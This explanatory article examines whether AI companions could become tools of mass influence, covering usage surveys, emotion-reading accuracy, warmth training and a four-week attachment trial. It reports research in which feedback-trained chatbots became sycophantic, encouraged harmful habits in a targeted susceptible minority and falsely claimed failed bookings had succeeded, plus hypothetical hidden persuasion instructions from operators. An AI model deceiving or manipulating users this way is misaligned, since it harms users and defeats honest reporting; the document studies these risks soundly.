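# Emotionally attuned AI companions as a means of mass influence

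## The claim that companion AI could become a means of mass influence

An AI companion is an AI system that someone uses for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some products, such as Replika and Character.AI, are built for this purpose, but many people use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT in the same way. Millions of people talk privately with these systems, and some come to trust them. Several writers therefore worry that a company or a government could use the systems to change what whole populations believe or do.

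*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, quotes an American surveyed in May 2026 who described lying down at night "exhausted from the day's toil" and finding the AI "a comforting companion". The company behind such a companion writes the instructions that the AI follows and can change them from one night to the next. It could add a line telling the AI to raise doubts about a certain candidate whenever the user mentions the news. The companion would keep its name, its manner and its memory of the user's troubles, and the user would never see the new line.

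The company in this example is the operator, meaning the company or person who controls a chatbot's instructions, training and data. Instructions are the quickest of these to change because they are ordinary text that the system processes before each conversation. Repurposing means taking a system that people adopted for one use, such as companionship, and using it for another, such as political persuasion. Adding the line about the candidate would be a small example of this.

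Whether a product counts as a companion depends on how people use it. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any AI system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. *AI Companions*, a Stanford report (Linthicum and colleagues, 2026), likewise calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". The Elon figures support this view. Among people who used AI for social or emotional purposes, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. A rule that covered only dedicated companion apps would miss most of this use.

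Companions also differ in what they can do. Some chatbots can only reply to the user, while an agent can also start conversations and act for the user, for example by booking a table or sending a message. All Tech Is Human's *AI Companions* contrasts companions with task-oriented agents and attributes different risks to each, but a company could build both into one product. The operator could then choose when to start a conversation and what to discuss. It could sometimes achieve its aim without changing the user's mind, for example by having the agent leave a story out of its summary of the morning's news.

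### How many people use AI companions

Estimates of how many people use AI companions depend heavily on what a survey counts. In an Elon University survey, 27% of US adult internet users had used AI in the past six months for at least one of seven social or emotional purposes. One of these was amusement or entertainment, so the figure includes people who used a chatbot only for fun. Of the 27%, 31% called their AI a friend, or about 8% of adult internet users. Only 9% had used it for romantic chat, or between 2% and 3% of adult internet users.

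*Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a survey by Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital, in which 33% of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries had used AI as a companion. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was a middling one. *Global study finds a third of young people have an AI companion* (Crossmap News, 2026) describes a separate survey in 11 countries by Young Life, a Christian youth organisation, which found that more than a third of young people had an AI companion. Most of those who had one said they could open up to it more easily than to certain friends or family members.

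A larger group than these users already talks to chatbots for other reasons and could drift into companionship. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports a 2026 Pew Research Center finding that 49% of US adults used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) gives a higher figure, with 65% of US adults having used a language model in the past week. These figures are hard to reconcile, since anyone who used a chatbot in the past week is a chatbot user. The gap presumably comes from differences in question wording and sampling, and it is a reason to treat all of these percentages as rough.

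Political use is much rarer. In the Elon survey, 11% of companion users had used AI to explore whom or what to vote for, which is about 3% of adult internet users. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had used chatbots for information on that year's elections. An operator who wanted to sway votes would need the companion to bring up politics, because few users ask about it.

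### The argument in six premises

The worry becomes easier to test once someone breaks it into steps. Six will do:

1. Attachment: people form lasting bonds with these systems.
2. Leverage: the systems can change what users think and do, and the bond adds to that power.
3. Delivery: the influence can reach users in ordinary use without driving them away.
4. Control: someone with a motive to influence users has control of a companion service, or can get it.
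5. Aggregation: the shifts in individual users add up to a collective effect.
6. Weak safeguards: existing safeguards would not stop it.

Leverage combines two claims, that companion chatbots can persuade people and that a user's emotional bond with them makes them more persuasive. The first could be true without the second. If a chatbot could persuade a stranger just as well as someone who calls it a friend, the danger would come from persuasive chatbots in general, and restrictions on romance apps would do little about it. The case against companions in particular therefore depends on the bond making them more persuasive.

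Delivery matters because persuasion experiments often pay people to sit through a conversation, whereas companion users are unpaid and may leave if the companion starts to lecture. An eight-week field experiment on hidden persuasion is therefore stronger evidence than a single laboratory session. The operator that controls a companion may itself want to influence users, or someone else may acquire the service, as the sale of Character.AI shows.

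Suppose that 8% of voters call their AI a friend, and that companions changed the votes of 3 in every 100 of them, all in the same direction. The total shift would be 0.08 × 3, or about a quarter of a percentage point, which would decide only a very close election. The effect would be larger if more people formed such bonds or if the operator also reached casual users, and smaller if rival operators pushed in opposite directions.

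The full conclusion requires all six premises to be true. If each had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance of all six being true would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The premises are not independent (a strong bond should make delivery easier, for instance), so the actual chance could well be higher. But someone who finds every premise plausible can still reasonably doubt the conclusion. Lesser harms require fewer premises. For example, a companion that talks one lonely person out of their savings does harm even if effects on individuals don't add up to mass influence.

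### Who makes the argument and who doubts it

*Artificial Influence* (2023), an early statement of the worry, compares a virtual romantic partner with a celebrity in an advertisement. The celebrity gives everyone the same message, but the partner could tailor its message to one user and, when asked what to have for dinner, name a restaurant that had paid for the mention. In the paper's political example, a user messages the partner after a televised debate, and the partner asks what the user thought and steers the conversation towards doubts about one candidate. E-International Relations' *AI Companions and the Threat of Weaponized Synthetic Intimacy* extends the argument to states, with examples including a Russian-made companion that offers mental health support while gently presenting the invasion of Ukraine as self-defence against NATO. The essay argues that journalists and officials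 cannot watch such conversations, and that a user whom the companion helped through a divorce may refuse to believe that it serves a foreign government. Knox and colleagues raise a slower danger, that people will come to be influenced more by AI systems and less by one another. *Synthetic companions, real risks*, from the American Institute for Boys and Men, lists manipulation and undue influence among five risks of companions, with commercial steering as its main concern. These works describe ways harm could occur. The debate and the Russian companion are invented examples, and Knox and colleagues call their own causal claims speculative.

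Doubters mostly object to the state of the evidence. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* found a growing body of correlations but little scientific support for general, population-level claims that particular design features cause emotional and relational harm. Those harms are also easier to observe than a slow change in political opinion. Linthicum and colleagues leave open the net effect of companions on individuals and society. An older objection is that closeness does not guarantee influence, since people argue about politics with relatives they love without changing their minds. Many companion users also do not feel close to the AI. In the Elon survey, 53% said it was not a friend, and 36% would not miss it at all if they could no longer discuss personal matters with it. However, as Newsday pointed out in its coverage of that survey, chatbot use is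 harder to study than social media because the conversations are private. The lack of documented cases is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it would be for public posts.

### How researchers measure influence

Much of the dispute is about the size of effects, which researchers report in several ways. A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. Pew's figure for chatbot use rose from 33% to 49%, an increase of 16 percentage points. The relative increase is 48%, because 16 is 48% of 33. The relative figure tends to be more common in headlines, and it makes small changes look large. For example, a candidate whose support rises from 2% to 3% gains one percentage point, which is a relative increase of 50%.

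Many experiments ask people to rate something on a scale, and they usually report effects in standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose people rate a policy from 0 to 100 and the standard deviation of their answers is 25. A conversation that raises the average rating by 5 has an effect of 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of that size would move a person from the middle of the group to above about 58% of it. If opinions were closer together, with a standard deviation of 10, the same 5-point rise would be an effect of 0.5. Researchers can use this unit to compare studies that used different scales, but it does not show how many people changed sides.

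A confidence interval shows how far chance could have moved a result. For the Elon survey, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 4,000 US adults and selected 1,000 who used AI for social or emotional purposes. Rainie and Husser (2026) report a margin of error of 3.68 percentage points, so the 31% who called the AI a friend has an interval of roughly 27% to 35%. By the usual convention, if pollsters repeated the survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share. The margin accounts only for chance in who was sampled, not for people who joke with pollsters or for differences between members of online panels and everyone else. In an experiment, a result is compatible with no effect if its interval includes zero, as when an effect of 3 points has an interval from −1 to 7.

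In experiments outside the laboratory, people do not always take the treatment that researchers assign to them. In a hypothetical experiment, researchers give 1,000 people a companion that argues for a policy and another 1,000 a companion that never mentions it. Only half of the first group ever open the app. At the end, 43% of the first group support the policy, against 40% of the second. The effect of being assigned to the treatment is 3 percentage points, averaged over the whole group, including those who never opened the app. If the app could change the views only of people who opened it, and nobody in the second group had access to the persuasive version, those 500 people account for the whole difference. The effect of receiving the treatment is therefore 3 ÷ 0.5, or 6 points.

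Comparing people who opened the app with people who did not is an unreliable way to estimate the effect of receiving the treatment, because those who opened it may have been lonelier, or more interested in politics, before the experiment began. The effect of receiving the treatment measures how strongly the conversations influence people who have them, while the effect of assignment is closer to what an operator would achieve across a population that is free to ignore the companion.

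## How AI systems read emotion and build rapport

The premises of attachment and leverage both depend on a companion responding to a user's mood well enough that the user feels understood. To do this, the companion must infer the user's emotional state from words, voice, face or behaviour, which is called affect sensing. When this goes well, it builds rapport, meaning that the user feels understood by the companion and close to it.

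### From a message to an adapted reply

Suppose a user, Maya, writes to her companion at 1:40 in the morning, "so he got the job. it's fine." The system has several signals. Her wording is flat, and people often write "it's fine" when it isn't. She normally writes in the early evening, so the hour is unusual. The system's notes from earlier conversations show that she and a colleague had applied for the same promotion and that she spent three weeks preparing. In a video call, the system would also have her voice and face.

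The system then infers a mood from these signals, in this case disappointment and perhaps some resentment. Some systems use a separate classifier that outputs a label such as "sad". A language model does not need the label, because it continues a conversation in ways that resemble its training text, where people tend to answer messages like Maya's with sympathy. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues that text carries more emotional information than people assume, and that the same process infers the mood and produces the supportive reply.

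The companion then adapts its reply. It writes that three weeks is a long time to work on something, and asks whether Maya wants to talk about it or think about something else. If she had sent the news at noon with a joke, it might have offered tips for the next interview instead.

Finally, the system can learn from Maya's reaction. She keeps writing for forty minutes and gives the reply a thumbs-up. The companion may save a note that she likes to be asked before getting advice, which affects only her. The operator may also add the conversation to its training data, which makes replies of this kind slightly more likely for every user.

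### How accurate the readings are

Some studies of affect sensing compare a system's readings with observers' judgments of what emotion a person appears to show, and others compare them with the person's own report of what they felt. Systems tend to score better against observers' judgments than against self-reports, so a high score can overstate how well a system detects what people feel.

Language models' ratings of emotion and rapport in text agree well with those of human observers. *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using Large Language Model–Based Assessments* compared a model's ratings of therapy sessions with those of human raters. Agreement was 0.74 for emotion and 0.81 for rapport, where 1 is perfect. An operator could presumably use the same method to track whether rapport with a user is growing. Language models also do well on tests of general knowledge about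 emotions. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five standard tests, on which people had averaged 56%.

Matching the emotions that writers themselves report is harder. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked each post as neutral or as expressing one or more of 27 emotions. Five language models and human readers then labelled the same posts. Both did poorly, but the models did better. The models found about half of the emotions that the writers had marked, and about 38% of the emotions the models named were right. Their F1 score, which combines these two rates and has a maximum of 1, was 0.40. Readers of the same age group, gender and race as the writer scored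 0.32, and readers from other groups scored 0.28. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, so current ones may do better.

Current evidence suggests that AI systems are weaker at reading emotion from voice. *VocalAffectBench* (Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) tested six commercial and open systems on 280 recordings of people acting one of seven emotions. The scripts fitted several emotions, so the words gave few clues. The best system was right 44.3% of the time and the average was 35.1%, compared with 14.3% for guessing. Almost half of all answers were "neutral", and the systems recognized only 15% of the fearful clips, which is a problem for a product meant to notice distress.

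Reported accuracies on older voice benchmarks exceed 90%. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, suspect that many of these scores come from including the same speakers in both the training and the test recordings, which lets a model learn how particular people sound. Real conversations are harder. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), a small pilot study, openly available models missed nearly all the sadness, fear and anger in patients' visits. The models still agreed with one another about 91% of the time, so their agreement did not show that they were right.

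Results for reading emotion in faces depend on the test material. In *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on portraits that four psychology experts had rated. For the five emotions on which the experts agreed most, the models' average agreement with an individual expert was 0.553, compared with 0.468 between two experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models scored this high when the researchers asked one yes/no question per emotion and measured the probability of "yes". When the same models wrote out their ratings, they averaged 0.425, so some earlier reports of failure probably reflect how testers asked the question. However, the portraits came from image generators, so none of the faces showed a real feeling. *Chehre* (2026) found that recent models still had low accuracy on 2,111 videos of faces.

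El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026), in *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, measured the gap between shown and felt emotion. They used recordings of unscripted monologues whose speakers had rated their own emotions on two scales, valence (negative to positive) and activation (calm to excited). On activation, an audio model's agreement with observers' ratings was 0.48, where 1 would be perfect, but its agreement with the speakers' own ratings was only 0.03. Agreement with speakers' own ratings was higher for valence, at about 0.3. For a language model reading transcripts, it rose to 0.8 on the passages that mattered most to the speaker and fell to near zero on those that mattered little. The same language model had decided which passages mattered, so the pattern needs confirmation. If it holds, a companion reads people best when they talk about things like a divorce or a lost job,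 which is much of what people bring to companions.

### Whether expressions reveal feelings

Better cameras may not solve the problem of reading emotion from faces, because psychologists dispute whether expressions reliably indicate feelings. A review led by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett concluded that it is "not possible to confidently infer happiness from a smile", according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in emotion expression research outlined in new report*. People smile out of politeness and scowl when they concentrate.

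Le Mau, Hoemann and colleagues (2021), in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, studied 604 photographs of actors acting out detailed scenes. Only fear, happiness and surprise had moderately consistent facial movements. Strong support for a fixed link between an emotion and an expression would have required actors to make the expected expression in more than 70% of the scenes for that emotion, and rarely in scenes for other emotions. Much of the earlier evidence for such a link came from asking people to pose, and Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that posed faces cannot show how people look when they feel an emotion.

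*How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, however, recorded how people in North America, Europe and Japan reacted to 2,185 evocative videos. Facial movements predicted the reported feelings very well when averaged over viewers, but individuals varied a lot. Such predictions would help a company learn how an audience reacts to a film, but would be much less useful for reading one user on one evening. *Beyond Valence and Arousal* notes that when people from different cultures label faces in their own words, they agree only on how pleasant and how aroused a face looks. It leaves open the possibility that sensitive cameras could detect more than human eyes do.

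On this evidence, text probably matters more than faces for companions, because users type most of what they want the system to know, often including how they feel. Memory should help too. When Le Mau and colleagues showed people a face along with its scene, the emotion people saw in the face changed with the scene, and stored notes about a user's situation give a companion similar context. None of these studies tested stored history or the timing of messages, so the value of memory for reading moods is only a reasonable guess. If that guess is right, legal limits on emotion recognition that cover only cameras and microphones would miss the most useful source of information about users' moods.

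A companion can also build rapport without reading the user's emotions very accurately. The reply to Maya would have worked if she had been angry, tired or relieved, since it offered sympathy and asked what she wanted. A wrong guess does little harm when the user can correct it in the next message.

### Why people respond socially to machines

People responded socially to computers long before computers could converse well. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program that picked out keywords and turned a user's statements back into questions, as a psychotherapist might. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him build it for months, asked him to leave the room while she talked to it.

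In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford ran experiments under the heading "computers are social actors". In one, people rated a computer's performance more kindly when they entered the rating on that computer than on another one, even though they knew that computers have no feelings. The usual explanation is that people apply social habits without thinking about it. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites recent evidence that desktop computers have become too ordinary to trigger the effect. A chatbot that uses someone's name and asks about their day provides a much stronger social cue, so that finding may not apply to chatbots.

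In 1956, the sociologists Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how television and radio audiences felt that they knew hosts who were unaware of them, and called this a parasocial relationship. Unlike a host, an AI companion answers the user and can refer to what the user said last week, which makes a one-sided bond feel more like a mutual one.

Self-disclosure then deepens the bond. According to social penetration theory, a long-standing account of how relationships develop, sharing something private makes people feel closer, which makes it easier to share more. Hwang and colleagues report that people tell chatbots things they would not tell another person, partly because they don't expect the chatbot to judge them or tire of them. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* adds that a human listener's own mood interferes with listening, and that users notice a companion's consistency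 and constant availability. The companion also saves each disclosure in its notes, so its next reply can be more personal.

To see how quickly this happens, Hwang and colleagues had 110 companion users talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, the users' perceptions of it had moved close to their perceptions of their own companions. How they saw their own companions strongly predicted how they saw the chatbot, which suggests that existing users can transfer their expectations to a new system fairly quickly. The study doesn't show that someone new to companions would bond in three weeks. The four-week trial of relationship-seeking AI in the next section is more informative on that question.

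### How training rewards warmth and agreement

Companies usually finish training a chatbot by having people rate or compare its replies, then adjusting it to produce more of what the raters liked. Raters often like being agreed with, and they cannot always tell when a pleasant answer is wrong. Training on their approval can therefore produce sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. In 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably sycophantic.

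Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, tested whether a warm manner alone makes a model less reliable. They took 1,617 real conversations with a chatbot and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on these replies. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

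The final version, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), appeared in Nature. The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task, and warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.43 percentage points on average, well below the "+10 to +30" in the abstract. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. The Oxford Internet Institute's plain-language summary, which has the same title (2026), gives the example of a warm model that entertained the myth that coughing can stop a heart attack.

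To check whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage, Ibrahim and colleagues rewrote the replies in a direct, emotionally neutral style and trained three of the models on them. Changes in these "cold" models' error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. Except for the smallest model on one test, the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.

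In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argued in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the training data caused most of these declines. They fine-tuned three small models on 15,870 conversations of the same kind. One version, trained on replies with no change of tone, also got worse. A Llama model lost 14 points on mathematics and 16 on a test of honesty after training on the unaltered replies. After warm training, it gained 2 on mathematics and lost 8 on honesty. Shi and colleagues attribute most of the loss to distribution shift, a mismatch between the long, casual conversations in the training data and the short factual questions in the tests. When they used 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests, warm training reduced accuracy much less.

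The papers disagree partly because they used different controls. In the Nature experiment, the cold versions mostly didn't get worse, which suggests that the conversations themselves didn't do the damage. But Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations and only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, which may forget more easily. The cold style may also have suited factual tests. Neither paper tested the other's control on its own models, which would be the obvious way to settle the question.

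Shi and colleagues' own results still suggest that warmth is partly to blame. On the better-matched examples, uniformly warm training lowered the honesty scores of all three models, by 23, 9 and 13 points. Training that matched the tone to the task, with warmth only for emotional support, did better on honesty in every case. In one preliminary experiment, a model rewarded mainly for empathy became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts. The two papers' findings on emotional users conflict. Shi and colleagues found that emotional messages made models more honest, though worse at medical reasoning in five of six cases.

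Cheung and Yang (2026) report in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* that warmth training also makes models easier to talk into harmful output, and that pairing warm replies with disagreeable users in the training examples reduced the problem. So a developer can probably make a model warm without making it much less reliable, but it takes deliberate work. An operator that rewards warmth everywhere and checks little else should expect some loss of honesty, and companion apps have more reason than most products to train this way. A later section covers whether warmth also makes a model more persuasive.

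### Influence that nobody intended

A thumbs-up button lets developers train a chatbot on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied what a model learns from such feedback. The researchers repeatedly retrained a small Llama model, which already had safety training, on ratings from a second language model that played the users. Some of these simulated users approved of harmful replies, such as ones encouraging a drug habit they wanted to keep.

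Within a few rounds, the chatbot was giving such encouragement. In another setting, a booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Nobody had told it to lie, but users gave it worse ratings when it admitted the error.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible. In the therapy-style conversations, short background notes hinted that these users were gullible or relied heavily on the chatbot. The trained model encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else sensible advice. A model gets the most approval by telling the two groups apart, because encouraging everyone would lose the approval of the other 98% and encouraging no one would lose that of the 2%. The result held even when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible. A companion's stored history of a user could supply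 similar hints.

This model scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data did little to stop the behaviour, even when they made up 75% of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot switched from lying to talking users out of the trip. When the researchers had the model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

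The experiments used only simulated users, and the researchers chose which replies those users would reward. They call one of their settings unrealistic. The study shows that the training method will find and exploit a small susceptible group if one exists and its members reward harmful replies. Some real users probably reward such replies, since people sometimes want support for a bad decision, but how many is unknown.

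In the political setting, which bears most directly on mass influence, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user's question implied, however extreme. The experiment didn't measure users' opinions, but such agreement would be more likely to harden existing views than to change them. Across a population, it would push people in opposite directions unless most of them started on the same side.

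## Attachment to AI companions and dependence on them

The attachment premise is that people form lasting bonds with AI companions. Usage figures cannot establish this, because people also spend hours on things they would hardly miss. Such a bond, where it exists, may help or harm the user. Research on companions often conflates use, attachment, and the effect of attachment on the user, so these terms need to be kept distinct.

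### Use, attachment, dependence and addiction

Use is how often and how long someone talks to a companion, and conversation logs are enough to measure it. Use is often modest. In a survey of 404 regular companion users reported in MIT Media Lab's *Supportive?*, 42% logged on a few times a week and 15% every day, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted less than an hour. As *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out, people who use a companion the same amount may enjoy it casually, get some extra reassurance from it or make it central to how they manage distress. A company can also increase use without creating any bond, for instance with messages that discourage users from leaving.

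Attachment is a bond that shows in reliance, a wish to return and distress at separation. To find it, researchers have to look at how users react when the companion is unavailable, or whom they turn to when something goes wrong. Suppose Maya, the user who lost a promotion to a colleague, talks to her companion most evenings. If the service went down for a week and she barely noticed, she would be a frequent user without much attachment. An article from Harvard describes how the researcher Julian De Freitas distinguishes secure attachment to an AI, which can be a source of reliable support, from a dysfunctional kind that can lead to anxiety.

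Dependence means continuing to want the AI even as it brings less pleasure or benefit. Psychologists distinguish wanting something from liking it. A smoker, for example, may still crave cigarettes after he has stopped enjoying them. Evidence of dependence therefore requires repeatedly measuring both how much the same people want the AI and how much they enjoy or benefit from it.

Addiction requires still more. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (Treuer and Incze, 2026) lists the core features of a behavioural addiction as salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), tolerance (the person needs more of it), impaired control, distress on stopping and damage to everyday life. Maya would have to keep failing to cut down while, say, losing sleep and missing work. A clinician could establish this by interviewing her, but not from a questionnaire about how fond she is of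 the companion.

### A four-week trial

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested attachment and dependence by varying an AI's relationship-seeking behaviour, which is behaviour that invites a bond, such as showing emotion, disclosing things about itself or expressing care for the user. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults, matched to the census on age, gender and race, and paid them to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Of the 1,996 who had at least one conversation, 91% reached the end of the study.

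All participants talked to the same language model, Llama-3.1-70B, at one of five intensities of relationship-seeking. The researchers set the intensity by changing the model's internal calculations rather than by writing instructions such as "be warm", because users can talk a model out of its instructions. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and transforms them in a series of layers before it produces a reply. The researchers collected thousands of examples that paired a warm, relationship-seeking reply with a cool, formal one to the same message. From these they computed a list of numbers called a steering vector. Adding it at one of the middle layers made the warm reply more likely, and subtracting it made the cool reply more likely.

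Steering replaces the model's own numbers at that layer, *h*, with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector and λ is the intensity. The trial used λ = −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1, with 0 leaving the model's behavior unchanged. In a preliminary study, 297 people confirmed that the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ increased and that its replies stayed coherent. The setting was also hard to override. When simulated users asked a steered model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, its score for relationship-seeking moved by less than 0.25 on a 10-point scale, whereas the scores of models that had only written instructions moved by about 4 points. Consistent with the earlier findings on warmth training, steering toward relationship-seeking also made the model more sycophantic. In separate tests, its sycophancy score rose from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5, although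 these tests covered a wider range of λ than the trial did.

The researchers also randomly assigned half of the participants to discuss emotional and personal topics and the other half to debate UK policy. Separately, they gave a random half an AI that remembered their previous conversations. Another group of 1,506 people had one session and answered follow-up questions about a month later. The researchers recruited this group from the same pool but did not randomly divide people between the two studies, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within either one.

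### Appeal that faded and attachment that did not

Most of the comparisons are between the two relationship-seeking settings and the two relationship-avoiding ones. In the first session, participants found relationship-seeking AI more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points, partly because participants tired of the relationship-seeking models and partly because they came to like the relationship-avoiding ones more. They never found the relationship-seeking models more helpful.

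Attachment followed a different course. Each Friday, participants rated their agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", the main measure of separation distress. Averaged over the month, ratings were 6 points higher with relationship-seeking AI. Participants with these models also felt better understood (by 10 points), relied on the AI slightly more and were slightly more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with it. Separation distress grew by about 2 points a week across all groups, and somewhat faster with the warmer models. Most of that growth came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Attached people should feel sad as the end approaches, but the timing makes it hard to say that the bond deepened steadily. Participants also felt less understood each week.

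Kirk and colleagues added a behavioural test because what people say about sadness in a questionnaire may not mean much. At the end of the study, they told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to the AI. Participants earned a fixed wage, so they were not paid for the extra time, but 44% said goodbye. The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month as after a single session, which suggests that politeness was not the only reason. Goodbyes were about as common with relationship-avoiding AI as with relationship-seeking AI, so people can evidently form some attachment to a chatbot that does little to encourage it.

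Participants who had talked to relationship-seeking AI also rated themselves 6 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who had talked to the cool models. A single session had no effect on this rating a month later. Emotional conversations raised reliance by 9 points compared with political ones, about three times the effect of a relationship-seeking manner. A rule that made chatbots more formal but still let people confide in them would therefore leave one of the main causes of reliance in place.

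Attachment, engagement and the wish for future companionship all peaked at λ = 0.5. At full strength the model put some people off, perhaps because it claimed feelings and experiences that they didn't expect from a machine. The trial had only two positive settings, so the exact peak is uncertain. Still, an operator that wanted attached users would have reason to stop well short of maximum warmth.

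Commercial models may be approaching this level without any such plan. The researchers gave 100 test prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had GPT-4.1 score the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. Scores rose by 0.95 points a year (confidence interval 0.69 to 1.21). The median model from 2025 behaved like the trial's model at λ = 0.28, a little over halfway to the setting that produced the most attachment. These scores come from one automated grader and cover models only through 2025, so they are not direct evidence about current models. A plausible cause of the rise is that developers usually collect people's preferences after a single conversation, when a relationship-seeking manner is most appealing. Those preferences overstate how much people will like it a month later.

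None of this improved participants' wellbeing. Relationship-seeking AI raised mood right after a conversation by about 2.5 points out of 100 more than relationship-avoiding AI did, but this difference shrank over the month. On questionnaires covering depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, the two groups differed by 0.00 standard deviations (confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). For loneliness and social connection, the difference was 0.04 standard deviations (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but a small average benefit or harm. People who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than people who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations, but no worse than people who had only one session. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something better.

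### What "1 in 23" means

Averages can hide people whose liking and wanting changed in different directions, so the researchers also fitted a trend in each for every participant. They measured liking by how engaging and likeable the participant found the AI, and wanting by separation distress. Both rose for 45% of participants and both fell for 18%. Another 14% liked the AI more without becoming sadder at parting. The remaining 23% liked it less but became sadder at parting, which the researchers treat as a sign of dependence forming.

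They then asked how much relationship-seeking AI added to this last group, using the "number needed to harm". This figure comes from medicine and gives the number of people who must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected. It is 1 divided by the difference between the two groups' rates:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (rate among the exposed − rate in the comparison group)

One extra person showed the dependency pattern for every 23 exposed to relationship-seeking AI rather than relationship-avoiding AI, or about 43 extra people per 1,000. Many people in the comparison group had the pattern too. Combined with the paper's odds ratio of 1.28, the difference implies rates of roughly 21% with relationship-avoiding models and 25% with relationship-seeking ones.

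People who use a companion usually get both a warm manner and emotional conversation. When the researchers compared people who had both with people who had a cool model and political topics, the number fell to 11. That is about 91 extra people per 1,000, with implied rates of roughly 27% for people who had both and 18% for people who had neither. This result is also more secure than the first. If the treatments made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in the predicted direction about 2 times in 1,000, compared with 25 times in 1,000 for the first result.

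Because the researchers assigned people to the models at random, the warm manner and the emotional topics probably caused the difference. But the pattern is a weak sign of dependence in any one person. The classification used only the direction of each trend, so somebody whose liking fell by a point while their sadness rose by a point would count as showing the pattern. The study measured wanting with a single question about sadness. It didn't measure whether participants had tried to cut down, or whether the AI interfered with their sleep, work or friendships, so the figures can't show whether anyone was addicted. The warm models also started with higher engagement ratings, which had more room to fall.

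Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28% of participants (0.68 × 0.41) would have shown both, but only 23% did. So growing sadness at parting accompanied growing enjoyment more often than chance would predict. For most participants, the bond looked more like ordinary fondness than craving.

The researchers paid ordinary adults to take part, and only a third of them had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. People who choose an AI companion because they are lonely might gain more from it, or become more dependent on it, than the average participant did.

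### Loneliness and wellbeing outside the trial

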